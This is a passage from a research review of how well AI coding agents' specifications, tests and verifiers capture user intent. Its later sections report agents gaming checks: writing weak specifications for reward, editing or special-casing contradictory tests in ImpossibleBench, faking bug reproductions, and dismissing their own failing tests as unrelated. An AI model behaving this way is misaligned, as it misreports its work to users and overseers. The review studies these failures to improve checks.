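A correct specification raised the success rate from 85% to about 95%. Knowing only which functions to edit raised it to 88.2%, so roughly three of those ten points came from location. The rest came from the specification's content, which includes details from the developers' fix that the issue may not mention. The gain therefore resembles the one Haeri and Ghelichi got from hand-written rules.

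The agent gained nothing by writing its own specification. In one Nagini run, 498 of the 500 submissions passed verification, and 429 of those (86.1%) resolved the issue, compared with 86.2% of all 500 submissions. Passing verification therefore did not indicate whether a patch was correct.

The results were better when the agent was given the location of the fix. It averaged 91.1% with the location, its own specification and a verifier, compared with 88.2% with the location alone, even though the scoring was stricter. That is about 15 more issues out of 500, so self-written specifications may help once someone has identified the relevant code.

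The second row of the table covers the hidden tests. For each of the 425 patches that passed them, an AI auditor searched for a new test that the developers' fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. It found one for 134 patches, nearly a third. (The paper reports 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 issues.) Some of these differences may not matter to any user, because the auditor treated everything the developers' fix does as required.

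Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes this gap. When they gave the agent correct specifications in structured English, 97.8% of its patches passed the hidden tests, slightly more than with formal specifications. Only 80.0% passed the audit, whereas the success rate with formal specifications hardly fell when a proof was required. But the auditor checked the patches from English specifications against everything the developers' fix does, while the verifier checked the patches from formal specifications only against what the specification states. To support the conclusion, the auditor would have to examine both groups.

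### Specifications that leave out part of the change

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfies it. Three AI auditors judged each specification on five properties, running candidate programs through the verifier and testing the axioms on the real code. They also saw the developers' fix and the names of the hidden tests. A specification passed if at least two auditors accepted all five properties.

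| Result | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Left out behaviour that the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Rejected correct code | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Accepted faulty code in the functions it covers | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excluded valid inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Contained a false axiom | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The most common failure by far was that a specification left something out, which the paper calls a lack of faithfulness. The specifications were usually right about what they did describe.

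One rejected specification concerns a Django form for choosing a date. If someone sent an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678, the server crashed with an overflow error. The code already handled ordinary invalid dates by returning text like "2017-0-23". The developers made it return "0-0-0" for the overflow, which the form then rejects as invalid.

The agent's specification allowed two outcomes, a valid date or a fallback, and required the fallback for both kinds of error. It didn't describe the returned text. All three auditors accepted the other four properties but rejected the specification for this omission, because a program could return the wrong text after an overflow and still satisfy it.

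In another run, the agent made the same mistake in its patch. It extended the existing error handler to cover overflows, so the function returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The verifier accepted the agent's specification and program on the first attempt. The agent also reproduced the original request and took this text in the output as evidence that the crash was gone, but the patch failed the hidden tests.

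The bug report, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes only the crash and doesn't mention "0-0-0". The audit therefore measured the agent against a decision the developers made later. Some omissions in the table are probably failures to formalise the issue and others involve requirements that no one had written down, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

An agent can also write a correct patch but a weak specification. For the deletion bug, the agent found the developers' exact fix within two steps. Its specification required only that the identifier be cleared and that the count not be negative, so a function that deleted nothing and returned 0 would have passed. The verifier rejected two drafts, both times because of Nagini's rules for reading a field, and did not help with the repair.

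Preconditions and postconditions also cannot capture some changes. Ma and colleagues tried their construction method on 266 larger Python tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and it failed on 22 of them with every verifier. Most of the patches for those 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things like internal data structures or side effects.

Agents' own tests are hardly more informative than their own specifications. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over several stages, compared attempts at the same stage. The average pass rate on hidden tests of the requested behaviour was 52.9% when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-written test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or already present.

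### Checking that everything else stays the same

Meta, the company behind Facebook, tests preservation directly. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) introduced the terms its engineers use. A hardening test passes when a tool first writes it and protects the code against later changes. A catching test should fail on a change a developer has just submitted, revealing a bug before the change takes effect.

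Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how the system works on changes that a separate model has flagged as risky:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code.
2. It lists mistakes that a programmer might make while pursuing that purpose.
3. It builds each mistake into the old version of the program as a mutant.
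4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
5. The system runs these tests on the new version and keeps the ones that fail.

A simpler variant treats the submitted change itself as the mutant, without inferring the change's purpose. It produced a failing test for 26 of 654 changes (4.0%), compared with 49 of 617 (7.9%) for the version that infers the purpose.

Many of these failures reflect changes the developer wanted, so hand-written rules and several language models filter the failures first. This filtering cut the human reviewers' work by about 70%. The reviewers then ask the developer a simple question, such as whether an expression that used to be true should now be false.

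In September and October 2025, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers about possible bugs. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 reports were false alarms, but the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. The researchers don't report how many bugs the system missed, and the code changes it examined were riskier than average.

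This design can't detect when a change fails to do what the user asked, because every test has to pass on the old version. For the Django bug, this excludes a test that checks whether the deleted object's identifier is empty, since that test fails on the old version. If an agent's patch left the bug in place, the remaining tests would all still pass.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) uses the developer's description to decide which behaviour changes belong in *C*. Its system, Testora, generates tests for a pull request and runs them on the old and new versions of the code. If the results differ, a language model reads the pull request's title, description and discussion, and judges whether the difference was intended.

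One pull request to the scientific library SciPy, for instance, was described as only adding support for more kinds of arrays to a function that estimates entropy. But it also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora classified this difference as unintended. The developers had merged the pull request without noticing the difference, and they fixed the bug after Pradel reported it.

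In four Python projects, Testora found 19 changes that had introduced a bug. Thirteen of the bugs were still present, and Pradel reported them after checking each by hand. Developers confirmed ten, and the other three reports were still open in March 2025. Testora also found 11 changes that had accidentally fixed an old bug. These changes also break the preservation condition.

### Tests that record a fault and then protect it

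When a test fails, many test generators revise it until it passes on the new code, or discard it, without consulting anyone. If the new code is wrong, the revised test may record the fault as expected behaviour, and it will then fail when someone fixes the code.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis took 145 pull requests from three Python projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the diff, and had it write tests for the changed lines. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version of the code.

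| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty version | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct version | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that protect a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal one. The real imbalance would be greater, because the usual tools discard the revealing tests, which fail on the faulty code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

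The researchers followed the protecting tests through up to 49 later pull requests. Between 83% and 91% still accepted the fault at the end, and nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. When the researchers combined many such faults in one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them.

These figures apply only to changes that already contain a fault the existing tests can't detect, so the share among all generated tests would be much lower. The faults were also artificial, and the model was small and had no description of the pull request. But the study tested a common workflow, in which a developer accepts generated tests because they pass.

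Comparing the new code with the old version could often have alerted developers to the fault. In 99.8% of the fault-protecting cases where a comparison was possible, the faulty behaviour had not existed before the pull request. A tool could show the developer this change in behaviour, as Meta's does, before adding a test that would preserve it.

### Properties that should hold in every version

Some requirements don't depend on a particular change, so a tool can look for them in the documentation or the rest of the project. One way to check them is property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a program generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it.

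In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 take the programmer's role in testing 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules, tested them and examined each failure before writing a report. Its instructions allowed only rules that the documentation, comments or other code supported. For a function that splits a dictionary into chunks, it proposed that joining the chunks should give back the original. Testing showed that the function returned the first chunk repeatedly.

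The agent wrote 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and the rest false alarms. They considered only 16 of the 28 worth reporting to the developers. An AI-based ranking helped, since 18 of the 21 reports with the top score (86%) were valid. The 50 came from the highest-scoring 80% of reports, so the share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower. The two reviewers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts.

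The researchers sent five of the bugs to developers, who merged fixes for three, including one in the numerical library NumPy. In another of the five, the agent had assumed that the function `easter` should always return a Sunday. It sometimes returned other days for the Julian calendar, which the maintainers said was intended. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes further bugs reported to developers, again after checking by hand.

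Random inputs are less useful for programs in which many threads or computers work at once, because a bug may appear only when events happen in a rare order. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, presented a system in July that uses formal models to search for such orders. Its agents work in a loop:

1. They read the code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and write invariants with evidence for each.
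2. They write a model in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. The model leaves out details that no invariant depends on.
3. They add logging to the real system, run it, and check that the model allows every recorded sequence of events.
4. A model checker explores the states that the model can reach and looks for one that violates an invariant.
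5. For each violation, the agents try to make the real system do the same thing, and save the result as a test.

Comparing a model with recorded events isn't enough to validate it, because a model that allows everything would pass. For example, agents could make a model of an election fit every record by letting each computer vote for any candidate. Checking the invariants catches this, because such a model would soon reach a state that violates them.

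Only 47.5% of the violations that reached the last step were real bugs. The agents used evidence from the system to dismiss another 48.8% as false alarms, then used these to correct the model or the invariants.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. They state that Specula has no false positives, because it reproduced the bugs in the real code. Reproducing a behaviour proves that it occurs but doesn't show whether anyone intended it, and developers had not yet confirmed that 21 of the reported bugs were faults.

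Specula looks for evidence of intent. Under the textbook rule for databases that keep copies on several servers, an entry counts as committed only after it reaches permanent storage. MongoDB can be configured to confirm an entry while it is still in memory, which is faster but less safe. Specula found this decision in the revision history and adopted a weaker invariant. A tool that relied only on general knowledge would have reported MongoDB's design as a bug.

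Specula can also check a proposed change. Developers of libgomp, the part of the GCC compiler that runs programs on several threads, asked for help with an unmerged patch that speeds up a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. Specula found that the patch could lose a cancellation signal, so that some threads would stop while others carried on. It also found a deadlock that had been in the existing code for at least five years. The patch's developer confirmed both bugs. The work took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

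The results depend heavily on both the procedure and the model. On five systems, Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs, while the same model found three with ordinary TLA+ tools and two without them. Specula found ten bugs with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet also faked six bug reproductions by forcing the system into illegal states. Checking a system cost between $19 and $168.

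### How many false alarms is a bug worth?

These are the reports on which people gave a verdict:

| Reports | Checked by | Number | Valid | False alarm or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, code changes at Meta | The engineers responsible | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| Maaz and colleagues, sample | The researchers | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Maaz and colleagues, top-ranked | The researchers | 21 | 18 | 3 |
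| Pradel, selected by hand | The projects' developers | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The systems' developers | 89 | 68 | 21 |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams filtered their reports to different degrees. The share of valid reports also depends on how common faults are. If a share *r* of all changes is wrong, and a check flags a share *d* of the wrong changes and a share *f* of the good ones, then the share of alerts that are real is

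r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 50 of them wrong. At the rates from Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment with rules a model derived from the request, one check would catch 47% of the wrong changes with no false alarms. Another would catch all 50 but also flag 33% of the good changes, or about 310.

| | Precise check | Sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes caught | about 24 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
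| Good changes flagged | 0 of 950 | about 314 of 950 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 100% | 14%, or one in seven |

The sensitive check finds about 26 more faults but adds 314 false alarms, or about 12 for each additional fault. If a developer can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes, as at Meta, they spend about an hour on false alarms for each extra fault. That is worthwhile for code that handles payments or medical records. If every alert takes an hour of debugging, the time rises to 12 hours, and the precise check makes more sense for routine changes.

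The precise check is also better when an alert automatically blocks a change or goes straight back to the agent for repair. A false alarm could lead the agent to break correct code. But this check misses more than half of the faults, so if a team uses it alone, changes that pass still need review.

Testora gives figures for the same choice. Pradel tested GPT-4o-mini on 164 differences in behaviour, 25 of them unintended. When asked a single question about whether each difference was intended, the model found 91% of the unintended ones, but 24% of its alerts were correct, or about 23 correct alerts and 72 false ones. With five narrower questions, it found 60%, and 58% of its alerts were correct, or about 15 correct alerts and 11 false ones.

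When faults are more common, a larger share of the sensitive check's alerts are real. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the unaided agent failed the hidden tests on 15% of the issues. At that rate, 150 of 1,000 changes would be wrong, and about 35% of the alerts would be real instead of 14%.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on the false-alarm rate, which may differ from the one in the experiment. Haeri and Ghelichi's precise check raised no false alarms on 18 correct programs, but a check with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of the same result. Among the 1,000 changes, a check with that rate would flag about 48 good changes along with the 24 wrong ones, so only a third of its alerts would be real. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for eight functions modelled on Python's standard library without seeing the documented rules. The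 tests detected 83% of the faults but rejected correct code 68% of the time. Among the same 1,000 changes, those rates would produce about 42 real alerts and 646 false ones, or one real alert in 17. A team should therefore measure a check's false-alarm rate on its own past changes before letting the check block new ones.

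## Is the check still worth something when one model writes both code and specification?

When the same language model writes the code and the specification, the check can fail in two ways that need different remedies. The model may misread the request and put the same mistake into both. Or training or instructions may push it to pass the check, and it may do so without doing what the user asked.

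Suppose a coding model misreads 100 of 1,000 requests, and a second model writes a specification for each request. Assume the specifications are otherwise perfect, so an error escapes only if both models misread the request in the same way. If the second model misreads 10% of requests independently of the first, it will misread about 10 of those 100. At most 10 errors escape, because the two misreadings may differ. If the second model instead repeats the first model's misreading 60% of the time, 60 errors escape. The check still catches the other 40, but a team that assumed independence would expect at most 10 errors to remain.

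The number of escapes is a product:

escapes = requests × P(coder wrong) × P(writer wrong, given coder wrong) × P(same mistake, given both wrong)

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

The last factor has been the easiest to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

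The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study is how often two models agree when both are already wrong, which differs from the 60% in the example. If the two models misread requests independently but agreed on 60% of their joint misreadings, six errors would escape the check instead of 60. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, whereas a request may have many possible misreadings, or one very tempting one, as with "remove duplicates".

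How often both models are wrong at once depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims. For one kind of classifier that reads a model's internal activations, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Applied to the 1,000 requests, those values would give:

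| Specification writer | Writer's error rate | ρ | Requests both models misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the coder | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |

In the table, switching to a different model family helps less than halving the writer's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues' own results also suggest that switching families helps little. Both classifiers accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from one family and 8.9% when they came from two. With another kind of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. But judging a short claim is much simpler than interpreting a software request, so the table shows how the formula behaves and doesn't predict error rates for code.

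Evidence about code comes from research on N-version programming, an old technique in which several teams write the same program and a vote decides each output. It works best if the programs fail independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

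The contest problems had precise descriptions, so ambiguous requests can't explain most of these shared failures. The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Stronger models had more distinctive failures. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, but Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

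Coding agents show a similar pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which people had written programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. Among pairs of faulty programs, 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 (55%) from different tools.

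The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three instead. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

A specification written by the same model could still avoid this mistake, because it only has to require that some circle of the given radius contains the three points, without giving a formula for finding the circle. Correlation between two programs may therefore overstate the correlation between a program and a specification. But some of the other failures occurred because the original document defined an angle ambiguously, and a specification writer would face the same ambiguity. The example depends on how often a specification repeats the code's misreading, and none of these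 studies measured that.

### A writer that never sees the code

Separating the two tasks takes less effort than finding a second model, and more direct evidence supports it. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written from the task description alone detected more faults than tests written after the faulty code.

Writing more tests didn't make up for seeing the code. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and had to question its own draft tests, it wrote 7,789 tests, but these detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Both sets covered about 97% to 98% of the code's lines, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) likewise found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

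Hiding the code stops the writer from copying a fault, but the writer can still misread the request in the same way as the coder. Even the tests written separately missed three-quarters of the faults. Some of those tests never triggered the fault, so not every miss came from a shared mistake.

### Clover's three-way comparison

Another approach is to require agreement among three things: the code, a description in ordinary language and the formal specification, which Clover's creators call annotations. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, tested this with GPT-4 and Dafny. Apart from one ordinary proof, each check rebuilds one item from another and compares the result with the original:

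| Starting point | What Clover checks |
|---|---|
| Code and annotations | Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations |
| Annotations | GPT-4 writes new code, which must give the same outputs as the original on five inputs |
| Annotations | GPT-4 writes a new description, and a separate GPT-4 call compares it with the original |
| Description | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the original |
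| Description | GPT-4 writes new code, which must give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Code | GPT-4 writes a new description, and a separate GPT-4 call compares it with the original |

The second check is meant to catch weak specifications. If the annotations for a maximum function require only that the result be at least as large as every element, GPT-4 might write a function that returns something larger than the maximum, and the outputs would differ.

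Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-style programs and four deliberately inconsistent variants of each. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 (87%) when a check could pass on any of ten attempts. It rejected all 240 inconsistent variants, all of which had passed the Dafny verifier. On 33 suitable programs from another collection, Clover accepted 24, all correct. Of the nine it rejected, six had real errors, mostly contradictions between the description and the preconditions.

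These are early results on small programs, and a current model would probably reject fewer correct ones. The larger limitation is that the researchers made incorrect variants by altering the description, the annotations, or two of the three items together, but left out the case in which all three change consistently. They reasoned that such a variant would be either meaningless or a correct solution to a different task. But if a model misreads a request and writes all three items from that misreading, the user does get a correct solution to a different task.

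Using the user's own words as the description helps only if GPT-4 reads them correctly. Sun and colleagues tested variants in which the code and the annotations shared an error that the description didn't contain. When GPT-4 rebuilt the annotations from the description, they differed from the faulty ones in all 60 cases. But people had planted those errors, and GPT-4 had no particular tendency to make them. In Lahiri's duplicates example, GPT-4 itself misread the request. Rebuilding the specification from that request could well repeat the misreading, and all the checks could pass.

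Clover also requires a description that determines one output for every input, which rules out many ordinary requests. Agreement between the code, annotations and description shows that they are consistent and that the annotations are probably not trivial, but it can't show that they match the user's intent. Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar limit for pairs of opposite claims. If two models accept the same claim and reject its opposite, their answers look the same whether both models are right or both are wrong.

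### What a reward for passing verification teaches

The discussion so far has assumed that the model tries to write an accurate specification, but training can reward it for writing a weak one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the result, and the model writes its own specification, it can get the maximum score for any program by writing the postcondition `true`. Less obvious omissions can also raise the score, because removing a requirement from a postcondition never makes it harder to satisfy. For example, Amster and colleagues describe a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

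One common training method scores a group of answers to the same task and gives each answer the advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight answers attempt the real task and fail verification, while the eighth returns a constant that happens to satisfy a weak specification. If the seven receive the same lower reward, each has an advantage of about −0.4 and the eighth has about 2.6. The update then makes the constant more likely and the real attempts less likely.

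*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Dafny code. The model's average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but when Tan inspected its answers, some had passed only because of flaws in the specification. One task asked for an algorithm to pack cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it.

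The model had not written these specifications, and it got no reward if it changed them, because the scoring program compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals. Freezing a specification before coding starts therefore prevents the coder from weakening it, but the coder can still exploit any weakness already there. Tan examined only five tasks at each stage of training, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase in reward came from exploiting weak specifications.

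Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks on how well the specification matched the request, how much of the solution the specification revealed and how hard the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. A new training run on these raised the share of verified answers from 9.7% to 31.1%. The drop from the first run's score doesn't measure how much cheating the filter removed, because the tasks were different and the first score gave partial credit for code that compiled but didn't verify.

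### Rewarding a specification for what it rejects

The more direct remedy is to reject or penalise specifications that faulty versions of the code can pass. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the reward. It runs an existing program on chosen inputs, and a language model changes each output to a plausible wrong one. A specification must first pass verification, and its reward then rises with the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

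For a function that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty, four of the wrong outputs are:

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Rejected by specification A? | Rejected by specification B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| [] | −1 | 99 | no | no |

Specification A excludes empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. B also requires the result to be in the list if the list isn't empty. Both pass verification, but A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.75, so training favours B. The 7-billion-parameter SpecRL model had 50% more verification successes on an unfamiliar benchmark than a model trained only to imitate examples, and its completeness score was 26% higher (both relative increases).

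SpecRL is meant to describe an existing program, so it gets its correct outputs by running that program. If the code may be faulty, the same reward would favour specifications that repeat its bugs. For a withdrawal of 60 from a balance of 40, SpecRL would record the faulty `withdraw` function's −20 as correct and might treat 40, the output the bank wants, as incorrect. A specification that banned overdrafts would fail verification and lose its reward, while one that described the faulty behaviour, like those Wang and colleagues found for faulty C programs, would score well. To check intent, the correct outputs have to come from the user or the request.

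Even then, this remedy only helps with specifications that are too weak. If a model interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each value when the user meant something else, it can write a specification that accepts only that output. The specification would reject many faulty versions, but it would also reject the program the user wanted.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted code and specification, and the audit's result overrides the verifier's. The audit covers the finished work, not the model's reasoning, because earlier research found that penalising signs of cheating in the reasoning taught models to hide them. Such an audit can catch an empty specification or a disabled proof, but if a language model does the auditing, it may misread the task in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

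### When the check contradicts the request

An agent can prioritise passing the check over following the request even without access to the specification's wording. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. They either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the request, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had violated the request.

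On tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. Language models monitoring the agents' work detected 86% to 89% of the violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the project tasks.

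*SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for longer coding tasks, cites two studies that link the behaviour to training. In one, reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the other, cheating examples made up only 1% of the earlier training data, but that was enough to make cheating widespread once reinforcement learning began.

Zhong and colleagues also tested several safeguards on the 2025 models:

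| Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5's violations fell from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on project tasks |
| Hidden tests | Violations fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Read-only tests | Agents could no longer profit from editing tests, but other workarounds remained |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | On project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's violations fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less |

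Some inferred specifications, like the edge-case rules that a model invented in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, reject correct code just as the altered tests do. If an agent must satisfy such a rule before it can finish, it may change correct code to do so, and the final report will show a pass. Keeping the specification hidden and fixed makes it harder for the agent to game, but also makes it harder for the agent to notice that the specification is wrong. A visible specification could still be useful if the agent can't change it but can, as with Zhong and colleagues' stop option, report that it conflicts with the request and let the user decide.

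## What do these results show about a model's grasp of human intent?

A model that writes a good specification may have understood the request, but it may also have reworded it, recalled a similar problem or described the code. A good specification could reflect four different abilities, and the evidence differs for each. For the duplicates request, they would be:

| Ability | What it would take |
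|---|---|
| Restating a requirement precisely | Turning "drop every number that occurs more than once" into a condition that a machine can check |
| Choosing the reading the person meant | Working out whether this user wants one copy of each repeated value or none |
| Supplying what the person left unsaid | Keeping the numbers in their original order, if the user expects that |
| Holding to the request when the code contradicts it | Still requiring [1, 3, 4] after seeing a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] |

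The evidence is strongest for restating requirements. Ye and colleagues' system did well on VERINA's carefully worded tasks, and newer models do well on realistic ones. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and 512 questions about what the clients wanted. Given the complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 93.1% and 96.2% on these questions, with half credit for partial answers. The models answered in prose, so trouble with formal notation could not lower their scores.

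Models are much weaker at filling in what a person left unsaid. With only the client's incomplete request and the project files, the same two models scored 41.4% and 35.1%, and produced passing software for 6 and 5 of the 100 tasks. Nobody could have guessed every missing detail, so these scores don't show a lack of understanding. But when models could question a simulated client first, they stopped asking too early. Across nine models, the average share of hidden requirements fully disclosed by the end of the conversation ranged from 34% to 54%.

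*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) supports the same conclusion for descriptions of research ideas that lack details needed to implement them. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right label in 67.5% of real cases, but only 1.5% of its answers were both right and fully grounded, so it seldom identified the gap properly. Once the researchers supplied the missing information, the model could write a description complete enough to code from.

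There is little evidence on whether models can choose the intended reading, because most benchmarks remove ambiguity before the test. If two users type the same words but want different things, neither a model nor a person can satisfy both without more information. A fair test would measure whether the model uses the context or asks for clarification. In Haing and colleagues' experiment, the programs a model wrote for a given problem nearly always either all met the hidden requirements or all violated them, which suggests that the model had a default reading.

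Models often write specifications that don't match the request. In Wang and colleagues' study, only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification. The instructions also affect the result, though. DeepSeek-R1 identified the palindrome bug but still wrote it into the specification because it interpreted its task as describing the code.

### Explaining a requirement and coding to it

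SWE-Clar also tested whether models that can explain a requirement then build software that meets it. After each conversation with the client, the researchers continued from the same context in two separate runs. In one, the model answered the questions, and in the other, it wrote the software without seeing them. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, had these results as shares of the 512 requirements:

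| Explanation | Code meets the requirement | Code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.3% | 7.6% |
| Partly correct | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| Wrong | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The explanation and the code usually agreed. Across the nine models, the code met the requirement in 86% to 91% of cases after a correct explanation, compared with 34% to 68% after a wrong one. Part of this difference may arise because some requirements are easier both to explain and to code.

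However, most of the errors that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, still made were in implementing requirements it had explained correctly. These made up 7.6 / (7.6 + 2.3 + 1.2), or about 68%, of its failures, compared with 34% for GLM-5.3 Flash, which completed the fewest tasks.

In one such case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that invalid historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error occurred. *SpecFirst* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that describe an existing program's behaviour in writing and then rebuild the program. In 26 of 50 sampled failures, the description was correct and complete but the code didn't follow it.

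More conversation doesn't necessarily help. When two models in SWE-Clar could keep questioning the client while they coded, the number of completed tasks fell from 49 to 26 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39 to 13 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Their explanations also got worse. SWE-Clar suggests that the models may have confused outdated assumptions with current requirements.

Models may also leave out a precaution that they can name. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied DNS resolvers, which are programs that look up the internet addresses of websites. One defence against attackers' forged replies is to randomise the capital letters in each outgoing question and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the pattern. When the researchers asked 14 models which security checks a resolver needs, 13 named this defence in at least one of three answers. The 14 models then wrote 42 resolvers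 from a security specification that didn't ask for it, and none included the defence.

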